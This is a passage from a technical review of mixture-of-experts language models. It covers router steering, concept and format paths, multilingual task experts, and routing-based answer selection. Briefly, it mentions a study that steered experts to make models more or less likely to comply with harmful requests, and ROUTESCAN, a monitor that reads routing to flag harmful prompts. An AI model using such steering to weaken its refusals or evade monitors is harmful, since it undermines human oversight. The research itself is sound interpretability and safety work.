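The two-answer measure also depends on the choice of foil. Lu and colleagues used one foil for each fact, and list as limits of the study that they didn't test other foils, longer answers or freely generated text. If the model writes one digit per token, comparing first tokens can't separate 408, the correct answer to 17 × 24, from the foil 418, because both begin with 4. The first digit does separate 408 from 308, but when the model writes out its working, it usually settles that difference earlier, when it carries or drops a digit.

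A model's preference between two tokens is a reasonable substitute for its answer distribution when the model answers in one token, without reasoning first, and almost always gives one of the same two answers, as with a yes-or-no question. In other cases, this preference is more useful for finding experts worth testing than for predicting how often each answer will appear.

The corruption is also a problem because adding noise to the subject obscures what the question is about, whereas all 64 rollouts of 17 × 24 start from the same intact question. An expert could restore a damaged question without affecting how often the model answers 408 rather than 308. The study of the planted response comes closer to measuring an answer frequency, but it measured how often the behaviour occurred across triggered inputs, not across repeated attempts at a single prompt.

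## Does forcing tokens onto other experts change what the model says?

If expert paths determine what a model writes, sending tokens down a different path should change the text. Routing steering tests this by making the router select experts it otherwise wouldn't. Athmaram and colleagues used this method to force tokens in Qwen3-30B-A3B onto chosen paths.

### Adding a bias to the router's scores

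In each steered layer, the software adds a constant *s* to the score of one target expert *j*\* before the router makes its selection:

$$\tilde{r}_j = \begin{cases} r_j + s & \text{if } j = j^{*} \\ r_j & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The router then fills the other places as usual. Most of the experiments used *s* = 8. In the layer with scores of 2.0, 1.0, 0.5 and −1.0, adding 8 to expert 3's score raises it to 8.5. Experts 3 and 1 then run, with gate weights of 0.998 and 0.002.

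The bias doesn't alter the hidden state, so if the text so far is the same, every expert in the first steered layer receives the same input as it would without steering. Any change in that layer's output must come from which experts ran and how their outputs were weighted.

This no longer holds in later layers, because the steering has already changed the hidden state they receive. Athmaram and colleagues usually steered layers 16 to 31, but once the model has written a different token, even the layers before 16 receive different input. The experiments therefore measure the total effect of forcing a path, including its effects on later layers and tokens. The method in *RARE* (2026) instead changes the hidden state without changing the routing.

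### Building a path and its controls

Ye and colleagues found that tokens with a common function tend to share a path, and Athmaram and colleagues built their target paths from such tokens. For religion, they took 20 Chinese words and recorded the top-scoring expert for each word in every layer. The target in each layer is the expert that scored highest for the most words. On average, 47% of religious tokens had the same top expert in a layer, compared with 19% of generic tokens.

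The main control is a path of experts drawn at random, one per layer, and given the same bias. Other controls used experts that matched the targets in frequency of use or output size. To test whether a path just makes the model repeat the words used to build it, Athmaram and colleagues built concept paths from Chinese words and measured the effect on English words, which share no tokens with the Chinese ones. They also kept a second list of English words that they didn't use to build the path.

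They measured the next-token probability of the target's tokens, such as digits or words about religion, and the share of such tokens in the text the model then wrote.

### Digits in place of types

The format test used the colon, which Ye and colleagues had found to follow different paths depending on its use. Athmaram and colleagues gave the model program code ending in a colon that introduces a type, and forced it to use the path for clock times in layers 8 to 39. With this steering, the model wrote strings such as "188108824081" instead of continuations such as "int = 0".

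Steering raised the share of digits in the text from 8.7% to 79.2%, while the random path lowered it to 1.8%. Athmaram and colleagues report a 44-fold increase over the random path, but the increase over the unsteered model is about ninefold.

The text clearly changed by either comparison. However, outputs such as "843.01 in,002" aren't clock times, so the path seems to have made the model write digits but not valid times. Steering also raised the target use's typical tokens for every switch between the three uses of the colon (types, lists and times), to between 2 and 40 times their level under the random path.

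### Religion and money

To test concepts, Athmaram and colleagues steered the model on 60 neutral English prompts, such as "Let me tell you about". The path built from Chinese religious words made English religious words 7.1 times as likely as the random path did on the first word list, and 12.4 times as likely on the second. Words on the first list became more likely on 54 of the 60 prompts. The religion path also beat each of 30 random paths. This is good evidence that the path carries something about religion that the two languages share.

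The absolute change in the probability of religious words was small, from 0.12% to 0.83%. The lower figure appears to be the probability under the random path, because the ratio between the two is about 7. In a separate experiment on the same model, the unsteered probability was 0.29%. If that also applies here, steering made religious words only about three times as likely as usual.

Steering towards money raised the probability of money words to 3.6 times the random level, but had no such effect on the second list. The generated text barely changed, and money words made up about 1% of it, no more than under the random path.

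Athmaram and colleagues then tried nine concepts. Religion and money had strong effects, at about 20 and 6.3 times the random level in this experiment, and law had a weak one. Medicine, nature, food, travel, emotion and time had no reliable effect. Neither the rarity nor the distinctiveness of a concept's words predicted how easy it was to steer.

Religious words also became more likely when the target was something else. The religion path multiplied their odds by about 13. The nature path multiplied them by about 5, and it made words about nature less likely. Part of the religion result may therefore reflect how easily this model shifts towards religious words when it is disturbed in several different ways.

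### Why the digits kept coming

The difference between formats and concepts might arise as the model writes. After one digit, another digit is more likely, so a short push could start a run that continues by itself. A single religious word in a neutral sentence might not have this effect. Athmaram and colleagues tested the first half of this explanation by steering only some of the 12 tokens that the model generated:

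| Tokens steered | Share of digits |
|---|---|
| None | 8.5% |
| First only | 21% |
| First four | 60% |
| All after the fourth | 41% |
| All 12 | 79% |

Some of these increases would occur without self-reinforcement, because the steered tokens are themselves more likely to be digits. If steered tokens were digits 79% of the time and all other tokens the usual 8.5%, steering the first four would give about 32% digits and steering the last eight about 56%. The actual results were 60% and 41%, so early steering did much more than this estimate predicts and late steering did less. Both differences would be expected if the text already written influences what comes next, since late steering has to counteract the influence of four tokens of ordinary code.

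The second half of the explanation is still a hypothesis. Researchers could test it by inserting a religious word into the text without steering the model and seeing whether more religious words follow.

Another, simpler possibility is that concept steering rarely produced a first religious word. With a probability of 0.83% at each step, only about 15% of 20-token continuations would contain one. By contrast, steering the middle layers gave clock-time tokens a probability above 40%. Religious words might also reinforce themselves if steering made them likely enough to appear.

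### How much of the effect comes from the gate weight?

Steering gives the forced expert a gate weight of about 0.96, compared with 0.42 for the top expert when routing is natural. The other seven selected experts share the remaining 0.04, so steering almost removes their contribution.

Raising *s* from 6 to 8 increased the probability of clock-time tokens from 13.9% to 45.7%. The target expert already ranked first in every steered layer at *s* = 6, so the increase came from the extra weight, which gave it a larger share of the output.

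To separate the effect of an expert's identity from the effect of its weight, Athmaram and colleagues forced either the religion experts or random ones into the selected set at several fixed weights. Random experts never raised the probability of religious words above the unsteered level. The religion experts raised it to 3.45 times that level at a nominal weight of 0.42 (95% interval 1.44 to 9.82), but had no effect at a nominal weight of 0.125, which is an equal share among eight experts.

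The software rescaled these nominal weights afterwards, so the weights actually applied were higher, at 0.55 and 0.27. The natural weight of an ordinary top expert, 0.42, falls between them, so the result doesn't show whether a religion expert would have an effect at that weight. The increase at the higher weight was also not statistically significant on the second word list.

Comparisons with matched controls gave similar results. Under full steering, the religion path raised religious words to 3.7 times the level reached with experts used equally often, and 6.6 times the level reached with experts whose outputs were equally large. On the second list, it reached only 1.5 times the level of experts with equally large outputs. So it matters which experts are used, but for some words much of the path's advantage over a random path may come from the size of its experts' outputs.

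Steering the middle layers gave clock-time tokens a probability of 41.8%, compared with 7.6% for early layers and 8.8% for late ones.

### Natural use and other models

Athmaram and colleagues tested whether the model relies on these paths without forced routing, using 64 fill-in-the-blank prompts for each of two concepts, religion and clock time. In one layer, they removed a target expert that the router had selected on its own and compared the result with removing a matched expert from outside the path.

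Removing a single expert had no reliable effect beyond the control's for either concept. Removing the religion expert lowered the probability of religious words by 0.26 percentage points more than the control did, but the interval, from a fall of 0.62 to a rise of 0.04, included zero. The probability of clock times was 99.98% without steering, so almost any single removal would have looked harmless. Other experts may also have compensated, as they seem to do when researchers remove most of a token's experts from one layer of OLMoE. A fairer test would remove the whole path of experts instead of a single one.

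Results on three other models were uneven:

| Model | Selected / total experts per layer | Concepts with their own path | Religious words, relative to the random path |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 8 / 128 | 6 of 6 | 7.1 times |
| OLMoE | 8 / 64 | 6 of 6 | 1.3 times |
| Qwen1.5-MoE | 4 / 60 | 3 of 6 | 3.2 times |
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite | 6 / 64 | 5 of 6 | 0.2 times |

Athmaram and colleagues conclude that the effect of steering depends on whether a concept has its own path. Their figures don't support this well. All six concepts have separate paths in OLMoE, but steering had little effect there, while Qwen1.5-MoE has the fewest separate paths and the second-strongest effect.

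OLMoE doesn't rescale its gate weights, which was part of the problem. The bias raised their total from about 0.4 to 0.98, making the layer's output much larger than usual. At that total, forcing tokens onto the clock-time path didn't increase the share of digits. When Athmaram and colleagues kept the total at its natural level, the share rose from 4% to 28%, but only 4 of 40 outputs began with a valid time. The steered text was also very unlikely under the unmodified model, with a negative log-likelihood of 5.9 per token, compared with 0.8 for the model's own text.

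Steering OLMoE towards religion seems to have made its writing less religious. A religious word appeared in 5 of 60 outputs without steering, but in only one under each of the two steering settings.

### Sending other languages to English task experts

*Multilingual Routing in Mixture-of-Experts* used a gentler form of steering to change models' answers to exam questions. It first compared how four models routed the same passages in English and 12 other languages. Routing was generally more similar to English in the middle layers than in the first and last ones. The more a language's routing in the middle layers resembled that of English, the better the model answered reading questions in that language. The correlation between divergence from English and accuracy was between −0.80 and −0.95 in OLMoE's middle layers, but weaker in gpt-oss-20b, at −0.40 to −0.60.

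This association could arise because routing a language through the experts used for English helps a model answer, or because the model already processes that language well and so routes it in a similar way to English. The researchers changed the routing to distinguish between these explanations.

To find task experts, the researchers measured how much more often each expert ran on English mathematics problems than on general English text. For most tests, they kept experts in the middle layers with a difference of more than 30 percentage points. They then raised those experts' scores, usually by half the standard deviation of the layer's scores, while the model answered questions in other languages.

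This is a small push. In the layer with scores of 2.0, 1.0, 0.5 and −1.0, it would raise expert 3's score to about 1.04, just enough for expert 3 to replace expert 2, with a gate weight of 0.28. In two of the six tests, the researchers used a stronger push that set the target expert's score to the highest in the layer.

The mathematics questions covered ten non-English languages, with 250 problems in each. The medical questions were multiple-choice and covered 13 languages. Average accuracy rose in all three models tested, including Microsoft's Phi-3.5-MoE, which selects 2 of 16 experts:

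| Model | Mathematics | Medicine | Experts steered (mathematics / medicine) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 76.4% → 78.0% | 68.2% → 69.1% | 22 / 23 |
| Phi-3.5-MoE | 57.5% → 58.9% | 57.8% → 58.8% | 12 / 2 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 68.9% → 71.5% | 63.8% → 64.5% | 9 / 6 |

The gains are small but fairly consistent. In mathematics, accuracy rose in 22 of the 30 combinations of model and language and fell in five. The largest gain was for Swahili in gpt-oss-20b, from 52.4% to 62.0%, and the largest loss was for Thai in Qwen3, from 84.8% to 80.4%. The evidence is weaker for any one model. A simple *t*-test on each model's ten changes in mathematics accuracy gives *p*-values of about 0.09 for Qwen3, 0.06 for gpt-oss-20b and 0.02 for Phi-3.5-MoE.

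The researchers also tuned the threshold and the strength for each model. If they did so on the same questions, some of the gain could come from picking the best of several settings.

Other results make it less likely that just any change to the router would have helped. Accuracy fell when the researchers steered layers slightly outside the middle range or promoted experts associated with non-English languages. Switching off experts never improved accuracy. In English, where the router already favours the task experts, promoting them lowered mathematics accuracy by 0.4 points in two models and 2.4 in the third. The study reports that random interventions generally did harm, but doesn't give figures for random experts matched in number and layer.

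The study's claim that models separate task experts from language experts is based on finding no expert that met the threshold for both. This is weak evidence for gpt-oss-20b alone, where 9 of the 768 experts met the threshold for mathematics and 63 met it for other languages. Two random sets of those sizes would have no expert in common about 46% of the time. The finding is more persuasive because it held in all four models.

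#### When the language changes but the answer doesn't

Chen, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Multilingualism in Mixture-of-Experts LLMs*, steered Qwen3-30B-A3B in a similar way. Promoting middle-layer experts associated with English raised average mathematics accuracy in six other languages from 80.8% to 82.7%. Most of the gain came from Swahili, which improved by 7.2 points, while the other five languages improved by an average of 0.8. Promoting experts associated with Chinese raised accuracy by an average of 0.7 points.

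Chen and colleagues also blocked the experts that run mostly on one language, in early, middle or late layers. Blocking the late ones produced an unusually clear split between the text and the answer:

| Language | Responses in the right language | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| French | 88.0% → 3.6% | 86.4% → 88.0% |
| German | 86.0% → 12.4% | 88.8% → 90.4% |
| Bengali | 97.6% → 24.8% | 84.8% → 72.4% |
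| Swahili | 90.8% → 85.6% | 54.8% → 20.4% |

In French and German, the model mostly stopped writing in the right language but solved as many problems as before. In Swahili, it kept to the right language but lost most of its correct answers. Whether the model keeps to the right language therefore doesn't show whether it can still solve the problems.

Athmaram and colleagues may have been unable to steer language because they worked in the middle layers rather than the late ones. In this study too, blocking language experts in the middle layers had little effect.

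*Do Domain-specific Experts exist in MoE-based LLMs?* (2026) reports that steering models towards domain experts, without further training, outperformed leaving them unsteered and supervised fine-tuning (training on example answers). This also suggests that promoting the right experts can improve answers.

### Small models built to be readable

*Geometric Routing Enables Causal Expert Control in Mixture of Experts* reports large steering effects in models with only 76 to 84 million parameters. The researchers trained the models on Wikipedia text, with 1,024 very simple experts in each of eight layers. Each expert responds to one direction in the hidden state and adds a multiple of one fixed vector to it. Converting that vector into word scores shows which words the expert promotes. For example, one expert promotes "before", "after", "prior" and "earlier".

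The router turns the hidden state into a position *p* with 64 coordinates and selects the experts whose own positions, called centroids, point in the most similar direction. To steer, the researchers move *p* towards the centroid *c* of the chosen expert:

$$p' = \frac{p + \lambda c}{\lVert p + \lambda c \rVert}$$

With λ = 1, steering towards an expert for time words raised the probability of those words by a median of 321% over 44 prompts. The prompts included unrelated openings such as "The recipe calls for", and the probability rose on all but one. On prompts chosen to suit the expert, time words' share of the next-token probability rose from 17% to 49%. Steering towards a geography expert had a smaller effect, with a median increase of 56%.

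Blocking one geography expert lowered the probability of place names by 23% on suitable prompts, but the control again blocked a random expert, which would almost never have been running anyway. Replacing the geography expert's output vector was a more informative test. It lowered the probability by 46% on suitable prompts and did not change it on control prompts.

Moving the position changes the scores of all the experts in a layer, so these effects aren't due to one expert alone. In one test, steering towards the time expert raised time words by 567%. The increase was only 41% when the researchers also steered towards a geography expert in the same layer, and 513% when the second expert was a number expert in a different layer.

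These experiments measured only next-token probabilities. The effects may also depend on the models' design, in which each expert can add only one direction to the hidden state. The researchers don't claim that the results extend to models with billions of parameters or with ordinary experts. An ordinary linear router in the same small models allowed comparable steering, which suggests that the geometric router is not essential.

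In the earlier *Multilinear Mixture of Experts* (2024), researchers trained a version of GPT-2 with 2,048 experts in each layer and steered it into writing about climate change, police brutality or foreign politics. But they chose the examples by hand and found that many other experts didn't steer the text in any interpretable way. They also added a vector to the layer's input, so we can't attribute the change in the text to the choice of experts alone.

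### Following a document instead of memory

Fayyaz, Modarressi and colleagues (2025), in *Steering MoE LLMs via Expert (De)Activation*, tried to make models answer from a supplied document even when it contradicts what they learned in training. In one example, the document stated that Google developed the iPod. Qwen3 answered "Apple" without steering and "Google" with it.

To find the relevant experts, they ran reading questions with and without the passage that contains the answer. They then compared how often each expert ran on the tokens of the question:

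$$\Delta_j = p_j(\text{with document}) - p_j(\text{without document})$$

Experts with a high Δ are candidates for promotion, and those with a low Δ for blocking. Promotion sets an expert's score slightly above the highest in its layer, and blocking sets it slightly below the lowest. This avoids the extreme gate weights that come from adding 8. In the layer with four experts, promoting expert 3 this way would give experts 1 and 3 gate weights of about 0.50 each.

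In practice, the method mostly blocks experts. For Qwen3-30B-A3B, Fayyaz and colleagues blocked 500 of the 6,144 experts and forced none on. They found that forcing experts on made the text less fluent much sooner than blocking them did.

The table below gives accuracy on three of the six tests. In the first, the document contains altered facts. In the second, the answer is missing and the model should reply that it can't answer. The third is a control with ordinary reading questions.

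| Model | Altered facts | Missing answers | Ordinary questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 81% → 97% | 47% → 59% | 95% → 95% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 83% → 97% | 37% → 43% | 95% → 98% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 75% → 91% | 28% → 24% | 96% → 92% |
| Phi-3.5-MoE | 39% → 60% | 29% → 39% | 98% → 95% |
| OLMoE | 97% → 94% | 26% → 38% | 84% → 83% |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 47% → 74% | 49% → 28% | 95% → 88% |

The 27-point improvement in the abstract matches Mixtral's result on altered facts. The same steering lowered Mixtral's score by 21 points on missing answers and 7 on ordinary questions, so the model may have become more likely to give something from the document as its answer, whether or not the document answered the question. The steering was also drastic, since it blocked 100 of Mixtral's 256 experts. Qwen3 and gpt-oss-120b are better evidence for selective control, because they improved on altered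 facts and missing answers without losing accuracy on ordinary questions.

The method used to rank experts made a large difference. Blocking 500 experts chosen by Δ raised Qwen3's accuracy on altered facts to 97%. Blocking 500 chosen by a log-odds ratio, which like lift can rank rarely used experts highly, gave 82%, almost the same as no steering. An atlas built from differences may therefore be more useful for choosing which experts to steer than one built from ratios.

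Fayyaz and colleagues also used the method to make models more or less likely to comply with harmful requests. This is the part of the study where they compared their chosen experts with random ones.

### Which effects reach the answer?

The experiments measured their effects at different levels, and several tested only one:

| Intervention | Next token | Generated text | Answers |
|---|---|---|---|
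| Forcing the money path | More money words | No more money words | Not tested |
| Forcing the clock-time path | More digits | Mostly digits | Not tested |
| Steering small geometric models | More words of the chosen kind | Not tested | Not tested |
| Blocking late French experts | Not tested | Usually the wrong language | About as accurate |
| Promoting English task experts | Not tested | Not tested | 0.7 to 2.6 points more accurate on average |
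| Steering towards the document | Not tested | Not tested | Often follow the document more, with losses in some models |

Only concept steering clearly stopped at the next token. The geometric effects might have gone further, but nobody measured whether they did.

The starting probability matters here, as it did in the rescue by expert 69, and it may explain much of the difference between the religion result and the changed answers. Multiplying the odds of a religious word by 7 raises its probability only from 0.12% to 0.83%. If a path multiplied the odds of the answer 308 to 17 × 24 by 7, that answer would go from 31% of rollouts to about 76%.

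None of these studies tested for such a path. Their accuracy figures are averages over many questions, so they don't show how the answers to any one question shifted. Qwen3's gain in mathematics was 38 more correct answers out of 2,500. Steering could have reversed the usual answer to a few dozen questions, or slightly raised the chance of a correct answer on every question. To find out which, researchers would have to sample answers to each question repeatedly, with and without steering.

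## Do runs that reach the same answer share a routing state?

*Does the Same Token Mean the Same State?* provides the most direct evidence linking routing to the different answers that a model gives to one question. The study had models attempt each problem 64 times and recorded the routing throughout. Attempts with similar routing near the end of the response usually gave the same answer. But the study did not test whether changing the routing would change the answer.

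### Same token, different experts

The researchers tested gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b at three levels of reasoning effort, and two versions each of Qwen3-30B-A3B and Qwen3-Next-80B-A3B. The problems came from four mathematics competitions, a programming benchmark, and GPQA, a set of graduate-level multiple-choice science questions. They sampled 310,400 rollouts in total.

Routing depends partly on the token itself, so the researchers compared rollouts at tokens that recur in all of them: the marker that ends the reasoning, the marker that opens the final answer, and words such as "so". They recorded the routing in the step that predicts each token, so it depended only on the text before that token.

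The models routed the same token to different experts depending on the context. The researchers compared Qwen's routing at the marker that ends its message across ten problems from one competition. Fewer than 5% of nearest neighbours (the rollouts with the most similar routing) came from a different problem. In gpt-oss, at the marker that opens the final response, fewer than 1% of nearest neighbours came from a different effort setting. That setting is a single line in the prompt, such as "Reasoning: low", and doesn't alter the model's parameters.

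These percentages don't show how much the routing differed. If rollouts of one problem shared 90% of their routing and rollouts of different problems shared 88%, every rollout's nearest neighbour could still come from the same problem. The result is therefore compatible with the small effects of context that Olson and colleagues found for single words.

### Measuring similarity between routings

To compare two rollouts, the researchers turned each one's routing into a long list of gate weights, with one entry for every expert in every layer. The list for gpt-oss-20b has 24 × 32 = 768 entries, most of them zero at any one token. When they read several tokens, they averaged the lists. They then computed the weighted Jaccard similarity of each pair of lists *v* and *w*,

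$$\text{similarity}(v, w) = \frac{\sum_j \min(v_j, w_j)}{\sum_j \max(v_j, w_j)}$$

which is 1 for identical lists and 0 for lists with no experts in common. For a single layer with three experts, suppose one rollout has average weights of (0.6, 0.4, 0) and another has (0.5, 0.2, 0.3). The smaller values add up to 0.5 + 0.2 + 0 = 0.7 and the larger ones to 0.6 + 0.4 + 0.3 = 1.3, so the similarity is 0.7/1.3 ≈ 0.54. The two rollouts have 70% of their gate weight in common, which is more than a score of 0.54 might suggest.

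### Do neighbours give the same answer?

The next step was to check whether each rollout's nearest neighbour had the same final answer. Some matches would occur by chance, especially if one answer is very common. If *n<sub>a</sub>* of the *N* rollouts end in answer *a*, the chance level is

$$b = \frac{\sum_a n_a (n_a - 1)}{N(N-1)}$$

For the 64 rollouts of 17 × 24 that split 40, 20 and 4, this gives

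$$b = \frac{40 \times 39 + 20 \times 19 + 4 \times 3}{64 \times 63} = \frac{1{,}952}{4{,}032} \approx 0.48$$

The raw purity *p* is the fraction of nearest neighbours with the same answer. The corrected purity is (*p* − *b*)/(1 − *b*), where *b* is the raw purity expected by chance. It is 0 at chance and 1 when every neighbour matches. With *b* = 0.48, a raw purity of 0.90 becomes (0.90 − 0.48)/(1 − 0.48) ≈ 0.81.

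The researchers averaged the routing over 16 tokens, starting at the marker that opens the final answer. Corrected purity was 0.86 on GPQA, and on two mathematics competitions it was 0.59 (BRUMO 2025) and 0.54 (AIME 2025). It was at chance when they used windows at random positions in the response. With the 40/20/4 split, the three scores would mean that about 93%, 79% and 76% of nearest neighbours had the same answer. The averages exclude problems on which every rollout gave the same answer, because purity is undefined for them.

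The routing at the end of a response therefore contains information about which answer basin the rollout is in. The researchers also report that purity and the accuracy of choosing an answer by routing rose together as they read more tokens, with a rank correlation of 1.00. They argue that this shows a real link between the two, but any two quantities that both rise steadily have a rank correlation of 1.00, so this result adds little evidence for one.

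### Choosing an answer without reading it

Majority voting chooses the most common final answer among many rollouts. *Does the Same Token Mean the Same State?* introduces an alternative, Routing Agreement Decoding (RAD), which chooses a rollout without comparing the answers:

1. Find the marker that opens the final answer in each of the 64 rollouts.
2. Average the routing over the 16 tokens that start there.
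3. Compute the weighted Jaccard similarity between every pair of rollouts.
4. For each rollout, add up its similarities to its ten nearest neighbours.
5. Return the rollout with the highest sum.

This sum measures how tightly packed a rollout's neighbourhood is, not how many rollouts gave each answer. If the ten nearest neighbours of a typical rollout ending in 408 have an average similarity of 0.80, and those of a typical rollout ending in 308 have 0.85, the sums are 8.0 and 8.5. RAD then returns 308, although 408 is twice as common. The four rollouts ending in 418 are at a disadvantage because at least seven of each one's ten neighbours must have a different answer.

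On mathematics and science, where answers are short enough to compare as text, RAD was right 73.9% of the time, compared with 73.6% for majority voting. The difference of 0.28 percentage points has a 95% interval from −0.50 to 1.07, so using the routing gave no clear advantage over comparing the answers themselves.

RAD is more useful where voting fails, as it does in programming. Two correct programs are rarely identical, so voting on exact text rarely produces a winner, but RAD can still choose one of them. Compared with choosing a rollout at random, RAD raised accuracy on programming problems by about 10 percentage points for gpt-oss-20b and 6 for gpt-oss-120b, but by less than 1 point for the two Qwen families.

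The researchers also tried a version on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software problems that agents solve in many steps. Each agent made 16 attempts per problem. The researchers listed every expert that ran when the agent switched from thinking to acting, and chose the attempt whose list was most similar to those of its four nearest neighbours. The table covers the problems on which some attempts passed the tests and others failed, the only ones where the choice matters:

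| Model | Problems | Random attempt | Chosen by routing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 233 | 55.8% | 60.5% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 247 | 58.7% | 63.6% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 286 | 52.0% | 57.0% |

Over all 500 problems, the gains were 2.2 to 2.9 points. The standard error on these subsets could be as large as 3 points, so none of the gains is strong evidence alone, but all three models improved. Attempts with more steps also involve more experts, but length can't account for the gains, because choosing attempts by their number of steps changed accuracy by between −3.9 and +0.8 points.

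### How much of the match is the answer's own text?

A 16-token window can hold the whole answer when the answer is a letter or a short number. Rollouts with the same answer then share those tokens, and routing depends partly on tokens. Some of the similarity in routing may therefore come from the model processing the same answer text, rather than from a shared state that led to the answer.

In a stricter test, the researchers read only the routing at the marker, which comes from steps before the model writes anything in the answer space. RAD's accuracy on mathematics and science fell to 71.1%. The researchers say this keeps most of the gain over a random rollout, which is right 66.3% of the time.

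Part of that gain has nothing to do with similar routing, though. RAD discards rollouts that never open a final answer, and these are less often right. The per-model results allow a fairer baseline, which is a random choice among the remaining rollouts:

| How the rollout is chosen | Mathematics and science | Programming |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 66.3% | 61.3% |
| At random, among those that open an answer | 69.4% | 63.9% |
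| By routing at the marker only | 71.1% | 65.3% |
| By routing over 16 tokens | 73.9% | 66.5% |
| By majority vote | 73.6% | – |

The second row and the 16-token figure for programming are calculated from the published per-model results. On mathematics and science, choosing by routing adds 4.5 points with the 16-token window and 1.7 with the marker alone, so a little over a third of the benefit remains in the stricter, marker-only test. About half remains on programming, where 16 tokens cover roughly the first line of a program.

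By the time a model reaches the marker that opens its final answer to 17 × 24, it has usually written "408" or "308" in its working, and attention can bring that information to the marker. Measuring the routing in the middle of the reasoning is a better test of whether it differs before the answer is settled. The researchers did this for eight of the ten configurations, measuring at the last "so" within a set number of tokens. With limits between 256 and 4,096 tokens, RAD beat a random rollout by only 0.7 to 1.6 points. The gain reached 3.6 points when the limit was 32,768 tokens, the maximum length of a response.

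Purity followed a similar course in two Qwen models, rising early in the reasoning, levelling off, and jumping when the 16-token window reached the final answer. The early rise suggests that routing starts to differ between rollouts with different final answers before they reach those answers, though their text already differs by then.

#### Robustness to layers and weights

Over 15,188 comparisons, including the gate weights improved accuracy by only 0.22 points over comparing just which experts ran, a difference that could be due to chance (*p* = 0.25). Nearly all the useful information seems to be in which experts ran.

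The information is also spread through the network. Leaving out any tenth of the layers changed accuracy by at most 0.47 points, and the first tenth alone came within 0.7 points of the whole network. RAD therefore takes little compute, but these results don't help find a particular layer or expert that might determine the answer. A signal that appears in every layer could easily be a general effect of the text so far.

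### When most rollouts are wrong

To find out whether RAD detects correct answers or only common ones, the researchers built groups of 16 rollouts with a chosen number of correct ones. They used about 700 combinations of model and problem that had plenty of both kinds. The figures below are for routing read over 16 tokens from the marker that ends the reasoning:

| Correct rollouts out of 16 | Random choice | RAD |
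|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6% | 3% |
| 4 | 25% | 17% |
| 8 | 50% | 61% |
| 10 | 63% | 83% |
| 12 | 75% | 91% |

RAD did worse than random choice when few rollouts were correct and much better when most were. It matched random choice when about 40% were correct, probably because wrong rollouts are often split among several answers, so the correct answer becomes the largest group before it reaches a majority.

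Similar routing therefore indicates that rollouts agree, not that they are right. On some of the hardest GPQA questions, RAD chose from a basin of at least 32 rollouts that had reached a wrong answer. Researchers can still use routing to study answer distributions, which include wrong answers, but they can't use the density of a group as a sign that its reasoning is sound.

### Prediction without explanation

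Routing can also be useful for monitoring even when nobody knows how it relates to the output. *ROUTESCAN* (Lv, Xu and colleagues, 2026) detects harmful prompts from the number of threads a graphics processor assigns to each expert. This number closely tracks how many tokens the expert receives, so an auditor can estimate the routing without seeing the prompt or the response.

In four models, a simple linear detector trained on several collections of harmful prompts had an AUROC above 0.91 on a collection left out of its training. AUROC is the chance that the detector scores a random harmful prompt higher than a random harmless one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

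Lv and colleagues made the harmless prompts by replacing the dangerous words in harmful ones, so the detector could be telling the two apart by the routing of those words. It also reads only the routing of the prompt, before the response begins, so its success doesn't show that the experts it relies on affect whether the model complies.

### Correctness can be read from routing, but does it affect the verdict?

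In *RouteVerify*, Du, Rossi and Hu (2026) tested a similar gap between prediction and influence by changing the routing. They gave nine models a problem and part of a solution, and asked each model whether the last step was correct. They used 290 pairs of partial solutions, each pair for the same problem, with a correct last step in one and a wrong last step in the other.

A simple classifier could distinguish correct from wrong steps using the router's scores, with an AUROC between 0.80 and 0.88 in the eight models with results. It used the scores of all the experts, including those the router didn't select, so its input contained more information than a routing state does.

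They then recorded the router's scores on one solution and inserted them while the model judged another, leaving the text unchanged. They measured the margin *M*, which is the log probability of the verdict "incorrect" minus that of "correct", each averaged over the word's tokens. A positive margin means the model favours "incorrect".

Swapping the routing within a pair gives one measure of the effect. With Δ for the change in margin, *C* for the correct solution and *E* for the one with the error,

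$$T = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(\Delta_{E \to C} - \Delta_{C \to E}\right)$$

Verdicts can appear to move towards the step that supplied the routing, giving a positive *T*, even when any foreign routing would have had the same effect. Suppose the margin is −2 on the correct step and +2 on the wrong one, and that inserting any foreign routing disrupts the model and brings the margin to 0. The changes are +2 and −2, so *T* = 2.

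Du and colleagues therefore added a second measure. They kept one text fixed and inserted routing from a wrong step and then from a correct step, both taken from a different problem:

$$D = M(\text{routing from a wrong step}) - M(\text{routing from a correct step})$$

In the example, both margins are 0, so *D* = 0. If the model used the routing as evidence that a step was wrong, *D* would be positive.

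When they replaced the router's scores in every layer throughout the step, *T* was positive in all nine models. The swap changed 6% to 23% of verdicts, compared with 3% to 11% for random changes of the same size. Using routing from unrelated problems changed more verdicts, 7% to 35%. *D* was clearly positive only in gpt-oss-20b, at 0.070 (95% interval 0.018 to 0.123). If no model had a real effect and the results were independent, at least one of the nine would still produce such a result about 20% of the time.

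Replacing the hidden state in a single layer, at the last token of the step, gave a clearly positive *D* in eight of the nine models, so the test could detect an effect. The two tests covered different numbers of layers and tokens, so their effect sizes aren't directly comparable. *D* also requires the signal to carry over from one problem to another, so it would miss routing that mattered only within a particular problem. Still, the router's scores could be used to predict whether a step was correct in models whose verdicts hardly depended on whether the inserted scores came from a correct step.

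This result comes from comparing the probabilities of two fixed words when a model judges a solution it has been given. It doesn't show what the same swap would do to answers the model works out itself.

### Changing the routing and sampling the answers

In *When Are Experts Misrouted?*, Yoon, Wang and colleagues (2026) come closest to a test on sampled answers. They first asked whether other experts could have done better at individual tokens. At each token of a correct solution, they replaced the selected experts in one layer with 32 alternative sets of the same size, one set at a time, and compared the probabilities of the solution's next token.

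In the last layer of Qwen3-30B-A3B, the choice of experts made little difference at most tokens. But at about 7% of tokens, called fragile, the alternative sets gave the next token an average probability of 50% or less. At these tokens, the normal choice gave it 40.2%, while the best of all the sets gave it 60.6%.

That 20-point gap overstates how much a better router could achieve. Yoon and colleagues picked the best set after seeing which token came next, and the best of 33 attempts will beat a typical one even if the differences are random. The result does show that changing the experts in one layer can considerably alter the probability of a token the solution may depend on.

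Next, they retrained only the last layer's router, which contains less than 0.001% of the model's parameters. They used about 2,000 correct solutions to adjust it towards the sets of experts that had made the next token more likely. They did this for Qwen3-30B-A3B and gpt-oss-20b, then sampled 160 responses per competition mathematics problem with the original router and with the new one.

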